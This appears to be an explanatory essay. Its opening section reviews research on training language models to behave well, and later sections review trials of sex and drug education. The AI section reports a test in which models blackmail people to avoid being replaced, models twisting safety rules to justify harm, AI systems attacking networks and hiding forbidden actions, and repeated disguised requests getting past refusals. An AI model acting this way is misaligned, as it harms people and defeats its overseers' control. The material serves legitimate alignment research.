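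The first demonstration used two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first spec explained them by the value of affordability, and the second by a fondness for American things. One copy of an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on documents about the first spec, and another copy on documents about the second. Both were then fine-tuned on the same conversations about cheese. The model trained on the affordability spec went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Because the fine-tuning was identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

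The team then used a test much like Anthropic's blackmail scenario, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent it. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations, with no tools and no such discovery to make. The rates of misconduct on two models with 32 billion parameters were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
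| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither stage alone came close to these last results. That may partly explain OpenAI's disappointing result, since its models were not trained on examples of good conduct after the documents. On Qwen3-32B, however, a very large number of examples with written reasoning eventually worked as well as the two stages combined, so the documents may matter less to a company with plenty of good examples.

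The researchers also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One stated the rules with little explanation, another explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, added more detailed rules. Explanations and extra rules both reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model twists its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

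That is good evidence that explanations affect how a model applies its lessons to new situations. It is weaker evidence about hazards nobody foresaw, because the team wrote the spec to address self-preservation and the temptation to protect one's goals, the same motives that the test provokes, even though they had not trained the model on the test scenario.

### How far good conduct spreads

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether lessons carry over to situations further from the training data. They wrote conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness and caution about irreversible harm, in fields including health, law and engineering. In one, a user asks about a supposed trial of turmeric for Crohn's disease that the assistant cited earlier, and the assistant should admit that it can't verify the trial. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning.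 That model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did better by a statistically significant margin on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. Conversations about health are unlikely to have taught it about those tasks directly, so something more general than subject knowledge must have carried over.

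The general trait can't be very strong, though, and a model that is honest about medical evidence may well be careless in other tasks. When the team compared OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, doing well on one alignment test was only weakly associated with doing well on another (the average rank correlation was 0.107, where 1 would mean that the tests always ranked the models in the same order).

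Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post also mentions recent cases where Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer networks or tried to cover up forbidden actions. By May 2026, Anthropic had used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every commercial model since Claude Opus 4.5. The models might have behaved worse without this training, but success in a blackmail scenario has evidently not guaranteed good conduct elsewhere.

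Training against a single fault can also carry over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not optimised for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models more than four times as large. However, carrying over from one test of deception to another takes less generalisation than carrying over from known hazards to unknown ones.

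### From good conduct to guarding knowledge

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how a model behaves when it has a chance to do wrong, not how well it guards knowledge of weapons. Guarding knowledge is harder, partly because the danger can be hidden. In the blackmail scenario, the emails make the harm obvious, and the model only has to decide against it. But someone who wants help with a pathogen can disguise the request as vaccine research, so the model must first recognise the danger. Filtering experiments with medicine suggest that a model needs some knowledge of neighbouring subjects to tell them apart.

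The person asking can also try again. A model that misbehaves in 1% of test scenarios seems fairly safe. But if a disguised request had a 1% chance of success each time, and the attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A low average rate of misconduct is therefore much less reassuring when a single detailed answer could cause the harm. In such cases, filtering has the advantage over teaching restraint for any subject on the filter's list.

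Researchers could test this directly by teaching a model norms about some hazards and then asking it about others. They could start with a base model that knows chemistry, computer security and biology about equally well, and use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous parts. The lessons would cover only chemistry and computer security, leaving biology for the test. One version would train on refusals alone, a second on refusals with reasons, and a third on documents about the principles and then on the same refusals. For comparison, a fourth would have hazardous chemistry and computer security filtered out of its pretraining data and would then train on the refusals alone.

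The researchers would then ask every version hazardous questions about biology, which neither the lessons nor the filter had covered. They would mix in ordinary biology questions to catch models that refuse the whole subject. They would disguise some of the hazardous requests, repeat them many times in different words, and count the answers that contained usable detail. They would also need to fine-tune a copy of each model to answer everything, to confirm that the original could have answered the questions it refused. If the models that learned reasons withheld hazardous detail in biology almost as well as in chemistry, and still helped with ordinary questions, that would support the claim that norms carry over to unforeseen hazards. If they withheld it only in chemistry and computer security, teaching would need a list of hazards, just as filtering does.

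A model tested on real biology could have learned its caution from the many warnings about biological weapons already on the web, rather than from the lessons. An invented subject would avoid this problem. Li, Tang and colleagues' artificial world of drugs and side effects would be a convenient place to start. The lessons would cover some kinds of injury, and the test questions would cover the rest.

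## What trials of abstinence-only and comprehensive sex education found

Since the 1990s, governments in the United States have supported two rival kinds of sex education. *Development of Contextually-relevant Sexuality Education* (Leung, Shek and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the late 1990s as many as 49 of the 50 states had programmes promoting abstinence until marriage. The Obama administration preferred to fund lessons that also covered contraception, and the first Trump administration went back to favouring abstinence.

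Supporters of abstinence-only teaching predict that lessons on contraception will encourage pupils to have sex. Opponents predict that pupils who don't get these lessons will have sex anyway, but without protection. Researchers have tested both predictions in trials that randomly assigned pupils or schools to different lessons.

### What each kind of programme leaves out

Abstinence-only programmes usually tell pupils to wait until marriage. If they mention contraception, they mainly stress that it fails, and Leung and colleagues describe many as relying on fear, shame and guilt. *Do Abstinence-Plus Interventions Reduce Sexual Risk Behavior among Youth?* (Dworkin and Santelli, 2007) cites a 2004 congressional review that found false, misleading or distorted information in 11 of the 13 most widely used abstinence-only curricula. Supporters now often call this approach "sexual risk avoidance".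 According to KFF's *Sex Education Programs*, they argue that it will delay first sex and reduce the number of partners, which should lead to fewer pregnancies and infections.

Abstinence-plus programmes also present abstinence as the safest choice, but they teach condom use for pupils who have sex. Comprehensive programmes teach both too but need not rank abstinence first, and they usually add lessons on relationships and consent. Safer-sex programmes, the closest of these to harm reduction, concentrate on condoms and may not discuss abstinence.

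Researchers use these labels inconsistently, so a programme's content is a better guide than its label. Underhill, Operario and Montgomery (2007), in *Systematic Review of Abstinence-Plus HIV Prevention Programs in High-Income Countries*, treat "abstinence-plus" and "comprehensive" as synonyms, while Dworkin and Santelli distinguish them.

### Four federally funded abstinence programmes

In 1996 Congress set aside $50 million a year for abstinence education, and states that took the money had to add three dollars of their own for every four federal dollars. The law required each programme's "exclusive purpose" to be teaching the benefits of abstinence. Programmes also had to teach that sex outside marriage was likely to cause psychological and physical harm.

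Congress then ordered an evaluation, which the research company Mathematica carried out for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs* (2007) gives the final results. The researchers chose programmes in Virginia, Florida, Wisconsin and Mississippi and randomly assigned children to a group that was offered the programme or a control group that was not. Each programme involved more than 50 hours of teaching. In Milwaukee, children could attend for two and a half hours after school every day for up to four years.

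Four to six years after the children joined the study, the researchers surveyed 2,057 of them, 1,209 from the programme groups and 848 from the control groups. Their average age was then about 16 and a half.

| Outcome | Programme group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Had no sex in the past 12 months | 56% | 55% |
| Had sex and always used a condom | 23% | 23% |
| Had sex and sometimes used a condom | 17% | 17% |
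| Had sex and never used a condom | 4% | 4% |
| Average age at first sex, among those who had had sex | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Believed that condoms never prevent HIV | 21% | 17% |
| Believed that condoms never prevent herpes or HPV | 23% | 15% |

The programmes had no measurable effect on sexual behaviour. This disappointed their supporters and contradicted their critics, who had expected more unprotected sex. The programmes left some pupils with less confidence in condoms. Surprisingly, this didn't reduce condom use, though the loss of confidence could still matter later in life. The programme group was slightly better at identifying sexually transmitted diseases from a list, with 69% of answers correct compared with 67%.

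The control groups in Miami and Milwaukee already received a good deal of sex education at school, so in those cities the trial measured what an abstinence programme added to existing classes. The figures for single cities are less certain because the groups were smaller. In Miami, 48% of the programme group and 43% of the control group had abstained for a year, a difference that could be due to chance.

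The programmes may also have come too early. They taught children in elementary and middle school and ended before most pupils thought seriously about having sex. Nearly all the children had friends who supported abstinence when the study began, but four years later, typically only two of a pupil's five closest friends still did. HHS notes that the results can't show whether a programme that continued through high school would work better.

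### An abstinence programme that delayed first sex

In 2010 John Jemmott of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues published a trial of an abstinence programme that encouraged pupils to wait until they were ready for the consequences of sex, rather than until marriage, and so did not meet the federal criteria. NIMH, the government institute that funded the trial, reports in *Teaching Teens About Abstinence May Delay Sexual Activity, Reduce Risk Behaviors* that the teachers were told not to discredit condoms and to correct false beliefs about them.

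The researchers recruited 662 Black pupils, aged 12 on average, from four middle schools in low-income city neighbourhoods. They randomly assigned each pupil to one of five courses, which met at weekends. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, reports how many of the pupils who had never had sex did so over the next two years:

| Course | Hours | Had sex for the first time within 24 months |
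|---|---|---|
| Abstinence only | 8 | 33% |
| Comprehensive (two versions) | 8 or 12 | 41–42% |
| Safer sex only | 8 | 52% |
| General health (control) | 8 | 47% |

After statistical adjustment, the estimates were 34% for the abstinence course and 49% for the control course. The abstinence course was the only one that significantly delayed first sex. Its pupils were also less likely to have had sex in the previous three months (21% compared with 29%, averaged over the follow-up surveys). Pupils in the comprehensive courses were less likely to have recently had more than one partner (about 9%, compared with 14% of the control group). None of the courses significantly changed how consistently pupils used condoms.

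The US Education Department's What Works Clearinghouse judged the trial well designed in its *WWC Quick Review of the Report "Efficacy of a Theory-Based Abstinence-Only Intervention"* (2010). But it cautioned that Jemmott's team tested several outcomes without adjusting for the greater chance that one would look significant by luck. That is a good reason to want a second trial, although first sex was the main outcome from the start.

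Jemmott's team compared each course only with the control course, so the table does not rank abstinence teaching against comprehensive teaching. *Abstinence-Only Education and Teen Pregnancy Rates* (Stanger-Hall and Hall, 2011) compared the two directly. In the abstinence group, 64 of 95 pupils had still not had sex, compared with 57 of 97 who took a comprehensive course, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.138). The trial therefore shows that this abstinence course worked better than lessons on diet and exercise, but not that it worked better than a comprehensive course.

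The course was much shorter than any of the four federal programmes, so its success can't be due to extra teaching time. Its tone may have helped. Zhang, Jemmott and Jemmott (2015), in *Mediation and Moderation of an Efficacious Theory-Based Abstinence-Only Intervention*, used questionnaires from the end of the course to look for what had changed. Pupils had more positive beliefs about the benefits of abstinence, and those who held these beliefs were less likely to intend to have sex, and then less likely to have it. Beliefs about the bad consequences of sex did not explain the effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that teachers should stress what pupils gain by waiting, though two of the three earn royalties from the curricula. Unlike pupils in most of the federal trial, these pupils had volunteered for weekend classes, which could account for some of the difference in results.

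A later Jemmott trial, from 2020, tested a religious and a secular version of a 12-hour abstinence course for teenagers and their parents. *Effect of Parent-Based Sexual Health Education on Parent–Adolescent Communication*, a review from 2025, reports that neither version significantly changed condom use over 18 months. One version reduced the number of recent partners, with a risk ratio of 0.57, while the other had almost no effect on that number.

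### Whether teaching both messages weakens either

Underhill and colleagues searched 30 databases for trials of programmes that taught abstinence as the best protection against HIV and condoms as the next best. They found 39 trials, which included about 37,700 young people in the United States, Canada and the Bahamas. The typical course lasted ten and a half hours, though one took 30 minutes.

In 23 of the 39 trials, the programme improved at least one kind of sexual behaviour. How often it did so depended heavily on what the researchers measured:

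| Outcome | Trials that measured it | Trials that found a significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about HIV | 24 | 20 |
| Condom use | 26 | 14 |
| Frequency of unprotected vaginal sex | 12 | 6 |
| Number of partners | 13 | 4 |
| Whether pupils had vaginal sex | 21 | 5 |
| First sex | 19 | 4 |
| Pregnancy | 7 | 2 |
| Sexually transmitted infection | 3 | 0 |

No trial found that a programme made pupils more likely to have sex, start earlier or use condoms less. This is fairly strong evidence that lessons on condoms don't encourage sex, because at least a few of the 39 trials would probably have detected a large effect. Underhill and colleagues counted 562 statistical tests across the trials, of which 155 were significant. Chance alone would produce about 28, so the successes are too numerous to be luck. But the 23 programmes counted as successes include those that improved only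 one of many outcomes, which makes the record look more consistent than it is.

Most of the trials compared an abstinence-plus programme with an alternative such as the school's usual lessons or a course on general health. They found that the abstinence-plus programmes did no harm overall, but without an abstinence-only group they can't show whether the abstinence message would have worked better alone.

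In Jemmott's trial, 33% of pupils started having sex after the abstinence course and 41–42% after the comprehensive ones, as critics of mixed messages would expect. The difference was not statistically significant, but the groups of about 95 pupils were too small to rule out a modest effect. Teaching about condoms may have weakened the abstinence message somewhat, but pupils in the comprehensive groups were no more likely to start having sex than those in the control group.

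Others worry that the abstinence message undermines the advice on condoms. One small trial compared abstinence-plus, abstinence-only and safer-sex courses and surveyed 388 participants six weeks later. The safer-sex group used condoms on more occasions than the abstinence-plus group. The researchers did not account for how often each group had sex, so the abstinence-plus group may have used condoms less often because they had less sex.

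Underhill and colleagues had also reviewed 13 trials of abstinence-only programmes, with 15,940 American adolescents, and found no consistent effect in either direction. *Shared Components of Worldwide Successful Sexuality Education Interventions for Adolescents*, a 2023 review of randomised trials, likewise describes abstinence programmes as generally doing little to delay first sex or prevent pregnancy. Jemmott's course is an exception, and its results are probably better evidence about that course than about abstinence teaching in general.

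### Low- and middle-income countries

*School Based Sex Education and HIV Prevention in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Fonner, Armstrong and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 64 studies, nearly half of them from sub-Saharan Africa. It included 33 of them in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. For behaviour, it used odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome with and without the lessons. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

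In the meta-analysis, pupils who had sex education were less likely to start having sex during the study (odds ratio 0.66), less likely to report more partners (0.75) and more likely to use condoms (1.34). None of the studies found that sex education increased risky behaviour, whether the lessons promoted abstinence, condoms or both.

These results extend the American findings to places where HIV is a much greater danger, but the research was less rigorous. Fonner and colleagues accepted studies without random assignment, including some that only compared pupils before and after the lessons. Teenagers get older during such a study, so their behaviour may change for reasons unrelated to the lessons. Many studies also reported too little data for the meta-analysis to use.

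The programmes' effects varied widely around the average. Only three of the 12 studies of condom use individually found a significant improvement, and the programmes in all three had also trained local health workers to advise young people. Pupils may gain little from learning about condoms if they have nowhere comfortable to get them.

The review can't settle the argument over abstinence, because only nine of the 64 programmes taught or emphasised it and few of those were evaluated for their effect on behaviour. In one study, an abstinence-only programme reduced the odds of first sex by almost two-thirds, which again suggests that some abstinence courses work with some young pupils.

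### Comparing states and counties

Stanger-Hall and Hall graded 48 American states from 0 to 3 on how strongly their laws and policies emphasised abstinence in 2005, then compared their teenage pregnancy rates. The 21 states with the strongest emphasis averaged 73 pregnancies per 1,000 teenage girls, while the 11 states that covered abstinence within comprehensive lessons averaged 56. The correlation between emphasis on abstinence and teenage pregnancy remained significant after the researchers adjusted for income, education, ethnic make-up and access to family planning through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

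They conclude that abstinence-only education does not reduce teenage pregnancy and probably increases it. The second claim goes well beyond what a correlation between states can support. Conservative and religious states may differ from others in many ways that affect pregnancy, and four adjustments are unlikely to capture them all. A state with many teenage pregnancies might also adopt abstinence education in response. The pregnancy rate correlated more strongly with the proportion of white teenagers in a state than with its abstinence policy, which shows how much else varies with the policy.

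The grades also measure written policy rather than classroom teaching. Schools often have leeway in how they apply state policy, and the girls who became pregnant in 2005 had probably taken sex education some years earlier. The randomised trial of the four federal programmes avoided these problems and found no increase in unprotected sex or pregnancy risk. To compare states better, researchers could check whether pregnancy rates changed after a state adopted an abstinence policy, relative to states that did not.

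Mark and Wu (2022), in *More comprehensive sex education reduced teen births*, examined 55 US counties where organisations received federal money for more comprehensive sex education, and estimated that the money reduced teenage birth rates there by more than 3%. The effect on the pupils who attended may have been larger, since the figure includes teenagers the programmes never reached. Nobody assigned the money at random, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers accounted for other differences between counties. But the study has a considerable advantage over most of the trials, because birth rates don't depend on teenagers answering a questionnaire honestly.

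### What pupils report and what the records show

Participants reported all the outcomes in Underhill's 39 trials themselves, even pregnancy and infection, except in one small trial that checked treatment records. Pupils who have just been taught that condoms are sensible know which answer the researchers hope for. The control group hasn't had the same lessons, so a programme could look effective when it has changed only what pupils are willing to admit.

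There is less evidence that sex education reduces pregnancies. Mark and Wu, quoted in CWLA's *Study Provides Evidence on the Effectiveness of Comprehensive Sex Ed* (2022), call the results of randomised trials on teenage pregnancies and births "mixed". An earlier meta-analysis of programmes in schools, clinics and communities concluded that they did not delay sex, improve the use of contraception or reduce pregnancy. This is a serious objection to all sex education, including comprehensive programmes, although none of the school trials in that analysis followed pupils for long.

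*The Long-Term Effects of a Peer-Led Sex Education Programme (RIPPLE)* (Stephenson, Strange and colleagues, 2008) describes an English trial in which researchers randomly assigned schools either to keep their usual sex education or to have pupils aged 16 and 17 teach it to those aged 13 and 14. The older pupils gave three one-hour lessons on relationships, infections and contraception. About 76% of the pupils they taught practised putting a condom on a model, compared with 27% of those taught by teachers. Both groups learned about contraception, so the trial did not compare comprehensive with abstinence-only education.

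The trial included more than 9,000 pupils in 27 schools, and the researchers matched the girls to official records of abortions and births up to about age 20:

| Outcome for girls | Taught by older pupils | Taught by teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a pregnancy by 18 | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| Had an abortion before 20, from records | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Had a baby by 20 and a half, from records | 7.5% | 10.6% |

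Records showed that abortions, the main outcome, were equally common in both groups. Births were less common among girls taught by older pupils, but the result was compatible with anything from a halving of the odds to a 15% increase. These girls also reported fewer pregnancies on questionnaires, and that difference was statistically significant, so the programme would have looked clearly successful in a study that relied on questionnaires alone.

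The questionnaire results may be misleading because many girls never returned the forms. When the girls were 18, the response rate was 61% in one group and 45% in the other, and girls who have had a baby may be harder to reach. But the records were also incomplete. They contained only 77% of the abortions the researchers expected, probably because some girls' postcodes were missing.

The trial also shows how an early benefit can disappear. At 16, girls taught by older pupils were less likely than the other girls to report having had sex, but by 18 the figures for the two groups were 72% and 73%. Dworkin and Santelli argue that a delay of three to six months has very little long-term value. That seems right for a 17-year-old, but even a year's delay may matter a good deal to a child of 12 or 13, the age group in Jemmott's trial.

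Virginity pledges, in which young people promise to abstain until marriage, have a similar record. Dworkin and Santelli cite a six-year study which found that pledgers waited somewhat longer than others to have sex but had no fewer infections on laboratory tests. Pledgers choose to take the pledge, so they may have differed from other teenagers to begin with. The result still shows that delaying sex doesn't necessarily prevent infection, since someone who waits an extra year may then have unprotected sex.

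Most trials are too small to measure biological outcomes well. Stephenson's team calculated that they needed about 4,200 girls for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in abortions from 9% to 6%. Half the trials in Underhill's review enrolled 535 people or fewer, and many of their participants were too young for pregnancy or infection to be common. The three trials that found no effect on infections are therefore equally weak evidence that the programmes failed and that better reported behaviour led to better health.

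Knowledge is the easiest outcome to improve and often the longest lasting. In Fonner's meta-analysis, sex education raised scores on tests of HIV knowledge by 0.63 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 74th percentile. A year-long programme in Tanzania still had an effect on knowledge three years later, but little of its effect on behaviour remained. Zhang and colleagues found that learning more about HIV and other infections did not explain why pupils in Jemmott's abstinence course waited longer to have sex.

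## What trials of drug education found

Like sex education, drug education has usually changed what pupils know more than what they do. Most school programmes have aimed only to persuade pupils to avoid drugs or start later. A smaller number, mostly outside the United States, accept that some pupils will drink or take drugs and teach them how to avoid the worst consequences.

### Police officers in the classroom

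Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.) began in 1983 as a joint project of the Los Angeles police and the city's school district. By the 1991–92 school year it reached about 6 million American pupils. *Past and Future Directions of the D.A.R.E. Program* (Ringwalt, Greene and colleagues, 1994) describes the original course as 17 weekly lessons for pupils in the last year of elementary school, when few have tried drugs. A uniformed police officer with at least 80 hours of training taught every lesson.

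The officer began with the harmful effects of drugs and the consequences of using them. Pupils then learned where pressure to use drugs comes from and practised ways of refusing an offer. Later lessons covered self-esteem, assertiveness, stress and advertising, and older pupils who didn't use drugs visited the class. At the end of the course, pupils took a stand against drugs and attended an award assembly.

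D.A.R.E. combined three theories about why children use drugs: they don't know the dangers, they have low self-esteem, or they can't resist pressure from friends. Ringwalt and colleagues report that programmes based on the first two theories had already done badly. Those that only gave facts rarely changed behaviour, and pupils in one personal development programme reported more drug use than a comparison group. Training in resisting social pressure had a better record, so there was some reason to expect D.A.R.E. to succeed.

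### How small the effects were

Ennett, Tobler and colleagues (1994), in *How effective is drug abuse resistance education?*, combined the eight most rigorous evaluations they could find. Ringwalt's report describes the analysis in detail. For each outcome, the researchers calculated an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much pupils' scores vary). The last column below converts each effect size into a percentile ranking, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. A ranking of 50% means no effect.

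| Outcome just after the course | Effect size | Share of comparison pupils whom the average D.A.R.E. pupil outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about drugs | 0.42 | 66% |
| Social skills | 0.19 | 58% |
| Attitude towards police | 0.13 | 55% |
| Attitudes about drug use | 0.11 | 54% |
| Self-esteem | 0.06 | 52% |
| Drug use | 0.06 | 52% |

The effect on drug use was not statistically significant. Of the three substances examined separately, only tobacco showed a significant reduction, with an effect size of 0.08.

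Ten years later, *Project D.A.R.E. outcome effectiveness revisited* (West and O'Neal, 2004) combined the evaluations published in scientific journals and found an even smaller effect on drug use, 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.08. If 200 of every 1,000 pupils would use drugs without the course, an effect of 0.06 would lower that number to about 184, and an effect of 0.023 to about 194. A third meta-analysis, *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (Pan and Bai, 2009), covered 20 studies and also found a less than small effect.

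The 1994 analysis measured drug use immediately after the course, at an age when few students use drugs, so a benefit could have appeared later. *Project DARE* (1999) reports on 1,002 people who had taken either D.A.R.E. or a standard drug-education course in sixth grade. At age 20, the D.A.R.E. group did no better on any outcome.

Only two of the eight early evaluations assigned all their schools at random, and one other randomly assigned two-thirds of its schools. Six of the eight also analysed pupils as if they were independent of their classmates. This error makes chance differences look significant more often, so it can't explain why the evaluations found so little effect.

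According to Youth Today's *a dareing rescue* (2001), D.A.R.E. had told its state coordinators that the government-funded study would give them "ammunition" against critics. But when the researchers presented preliminary findings in 1993, D.A.R.E. attacked the study and lobbied its funder, the National Institute of Justice, to suppress it. The institute declined to endorse the report, saying it was following peer reviewers' advice.

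The same study found that D.A.R.E. was less effective than other programmes that received much less government funding. Since most drug programmes of the time also aimed at non-use, D.A.R.E.'s failure may be due more to its teaching methods than to its message.

### The replacement curriculum

In the 2000s, D.A.R.E. America, which runs the programme, tested an alternative curriculum that also failed. *Fidelity of D.A.R.E. Officers’ Delivery of “keepin’ it REAL”* recounts that it then adopted *keepin' it REAL*, a course that other researchers had developed for middle schools. "REAL" stands for refuse, explain, avoid and leave, four responses to an offer of drugs. The course has ten lessons, with more discussion and role play than the original D.A.R.E. curriculum. D.A.R.E.'s version for elementary schools also teaches decision-making and communication.

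Earlier trials of the middle-school course had favourable results, but ordinary teachers gave the lessons, and Michael Hecht, who helped develop the course, led several of the studies. A version for fifth grade did not prevent drug use. Some evidence therefore supported the course D.A.R.E. adopted, but little of it concerned younger children or police instructors.

Sanchez, Valente and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a school-based substance use prevention program taught by police officers*, tested the version of D.A.R.E. used in São Paulo, Brazil, which they had no part in running. They randomly assigned 30 schools to ten lessons from police officers or to no programme, and surveyed 4,030 pupils in the fifth and seventh grades. Nine months after the first survey, they found no preventive effect in either grade. Among seventh graders, 27% of the programme group and 26% of the control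 group had drunk alcohol in the previous six months.

One result suggested harm. Of the seventh graders who were already binge drinking at the start, 24 of 40 in the programme group were still doing so at the end, compared with 12 of 35 in the control group. These numbers are small and the researchers tested many outcomes, so the difference could be due to chance. About a quarter of the pupils did not complete the second survey. They had used more alcohol at the start than those who stayed, but similar proportions left each group.

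The Brazilian course was a translation with little sign of adaptation. In one lesson, for example, friends plan to bring wine to a game, although Brazilian teenagers more often drink spirits. The trial is therefore better evidence about exporting the course than about its effects in American schools.

An American study has much more favourable results but a much weaker design. In *D.A.R.E./keepin’ it REAL elementary curriculum*, Hansen, Beamon and colleagues (2023) evaluated the fifth-grade course under a contract with D.A.R.E. America. They compared the pupils' results with an algorithm's prediction of what would have happened without the course, rather than with a control group of real pupils. The prediction was based on each pupil's age and initial attitudes, together with data from 25 earlier studies. A year after the first survey, 1.8% of the pupils had drunk alcohol in the past 30 days,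 compared with a prediction of 9.7%.

The pupils' drinking hardly changed from its initial level of 1.7%, so nearly all of the apparent benefit is an increase that the algorithm predicted but didn't happen. Much of the study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many children were learning at home and probably had fewer chances to drink with friends. A real control group would have lived through the same conditions. School closures also left the researchers with usable follow-up surveys from only 24% of the 6,122 pupils who started.

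### A billion-dollar advertising campaign

The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign took the message of non-use outside schools. *The Best Laid Plans* puts the campaign's cost at nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004. According to the official evaluation, by the research company Westat, the campaign used television, radio and other advertising aimed at young people and at parents who might influence them.

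*Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) used four rounds of home interviews with a nationally representative sample. The first round included 8,117 young people and the last 5,126. The campaign was national, so the researchers could not randomly assign some teenagers to go without it. They instead compared teenagers who had seen more advertising with those who had seen less.

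The evaluation of the US federal antidrug media campaign found no significant overall effect on whether young people started using marijuana or on whether existing users stopped, according to a US government audit quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*. Greater exposure to the campaign was associated with a higher rate of starting in one round of interviews, and over the whole campaign among girls and among children aged 12½ to 13.

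One possible reason, according to the evaluators' official report (quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*), is that the advertising made young people think more of their peers used marijuana. A teenager who sees repeated advertisements about refusing the drug could reasonably conclude that many others use it, and then find it more normal to try.

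That explanation is plausible but unproven. Teenagers who notice more anti-drug advertising may differ from others in ways that also affect drug use, and a few unfavourable results among many comparisons could be due to chance. The evidence that the campaign did no good is much stronger than the evidence that it did harm. D.A.R.E.'s 1994 revision included a lesson meant to prevent this kind of misperception, in which pupils compared their estimates of drug use with figures from national surveys.

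### Teaching pupils to drink more safely

Harm-reduction lessons succeed if pupils suffer less harm, whether or not they abstain. *Drug education in victorian schools (DEVS)*, the plan for an Australian trial, says such lessons may promote abstinence where there is evidence that this reduces harm, but not as a goal in itself.

The best-known example is the School Health and Alcohol Harm Reduction Project (SHAHRP). *Harm minimization in school drug education* (McBride, Farringdon and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial of it with 2,343 pupils at 14 schools in Perth, Australia. Teachers gave eight to ten lessons when most pupils were 13 and a second set over five to seven weeks the following year. Pupils learned facts such as how much alcohol a standard drink contains. They also suggested drinking situations they might face, worked out what could go wrong and practised ways to prevent it. Pupils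 at the comparison schools had their usual alcohol education, which at some schools also covered harm reduction.

The table compares the SHAHRP pupils with the others at three points after the first survey, the last of which was 17 months after the lessons ended. "Risky drinking" means that, at least once a month, a girl has more than two drinks on one occasion or a boy has more than four.

| Outcome | 8 months | 20 months | 32 months |
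|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol consumed | 31.4% less | 31.7% less | 9.2% less |
| Pupils drinking at risky levels | 25.7% fewer | 33.8% fewer | 4.2% fewer |
| Harms from their own drinking | 32.7% fewer | 16.7% fewer | 22.9% fewer |

The effect on risky drinking had nearly disappeared by the end, but SHAHRP pupils still reported fewer harms from their own drinking, such as fights and trouble with the police. They reported an average of 9.8 harms over the previous year, compared with 12.5 in the other group. This would be expected if the lessons had taught pupils to drink more safely. The lessons didn't significantly reduce the harm pupils suffered from other people's drinking.

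The figures for alcohol consumption are less clear. The paper's average numbers of drinks over the final year, 274 and 363, imply a gap of about 24%, not 9.2%, and both averages are quite imprecise. Whichever figure is right, there is no sign that the lessons encouraged drinking. At the end, 14.6% of SHAHRP pupils were non-drinkers, compared with 9.3% of the others.

McBride's team allocated schools at random, but one school assigned to the lessons chose to join the comparison group instead, so the trial was not fully randomised. Leaving out that school's pupils made little difference to the results. The loss of 24% of the pupils during the trial is a bigger concern, because they had riskier habits than those who stayed. The dropouts from the two groups were similar at the start, so dropout probably didn't create the difference between the groups, but the findings are less informative about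 the heaviest drinkers. McBride's team had also developed the lessons they were testing, and all the results came from pupils' own reports.

McBride and colleagues argue that SHAHRP reduced drinking more than abstinence programmes had. They did not test an abstinence programme alongside their own, and differences between countries, pupils and surveys make comparisons across trials unreliable. They also cite an abstinence-based American programme that reduced alcohol-related harm by 11% among pupils who drank without adult supervision, so a course can reduce harm without making that its goal.

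Researchers later adapted SHAHRP for Northern Ireland. *Steps Towards Alcohol Misuse Prevention Programme (STAMPP)* reports that their first study, which did not assign pupils at random, also found less self-reported harm at 32 months. The same paper describes a larger trial, published in 2018, that tested lessons based on SHAHRP together with a brief programme for parents in 105 randomly assigned schools in Northern Ireland and Scotland. Heavy drinking fell, but alcohol-related harm did not.

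This is the reverse of the final result in Perth, where the reduction in harm outlasted most of the reduction in risky drinking. The STAMPP researchers suggest that differences in method, pupils' ages or the wider drinking culture could explain the contrast, and that an effect on harm might appear later. Still, STAMPP, the most rigorous of the three studies, did not confirm that harm-reduction lessons reduce harm. It also can't separate the lessons' effect on heavy drinking from that of the parents' programme.

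### A recent course on other drugs

*School-based harm reduction with adolescents* (Fischer, 2022) evaluated Safety First, a course of up to 14 lessons by the Drug Policy Alliance, an American organisation. The course covers the effects of different drugs, how to judge research about them, how to reduce their dangers and how drug laws affect different communities. Before and after the lessons, Fischer surveyed 701 pupils, mostly aged 14 or 15, at six public high schools in New York and San Francisco.

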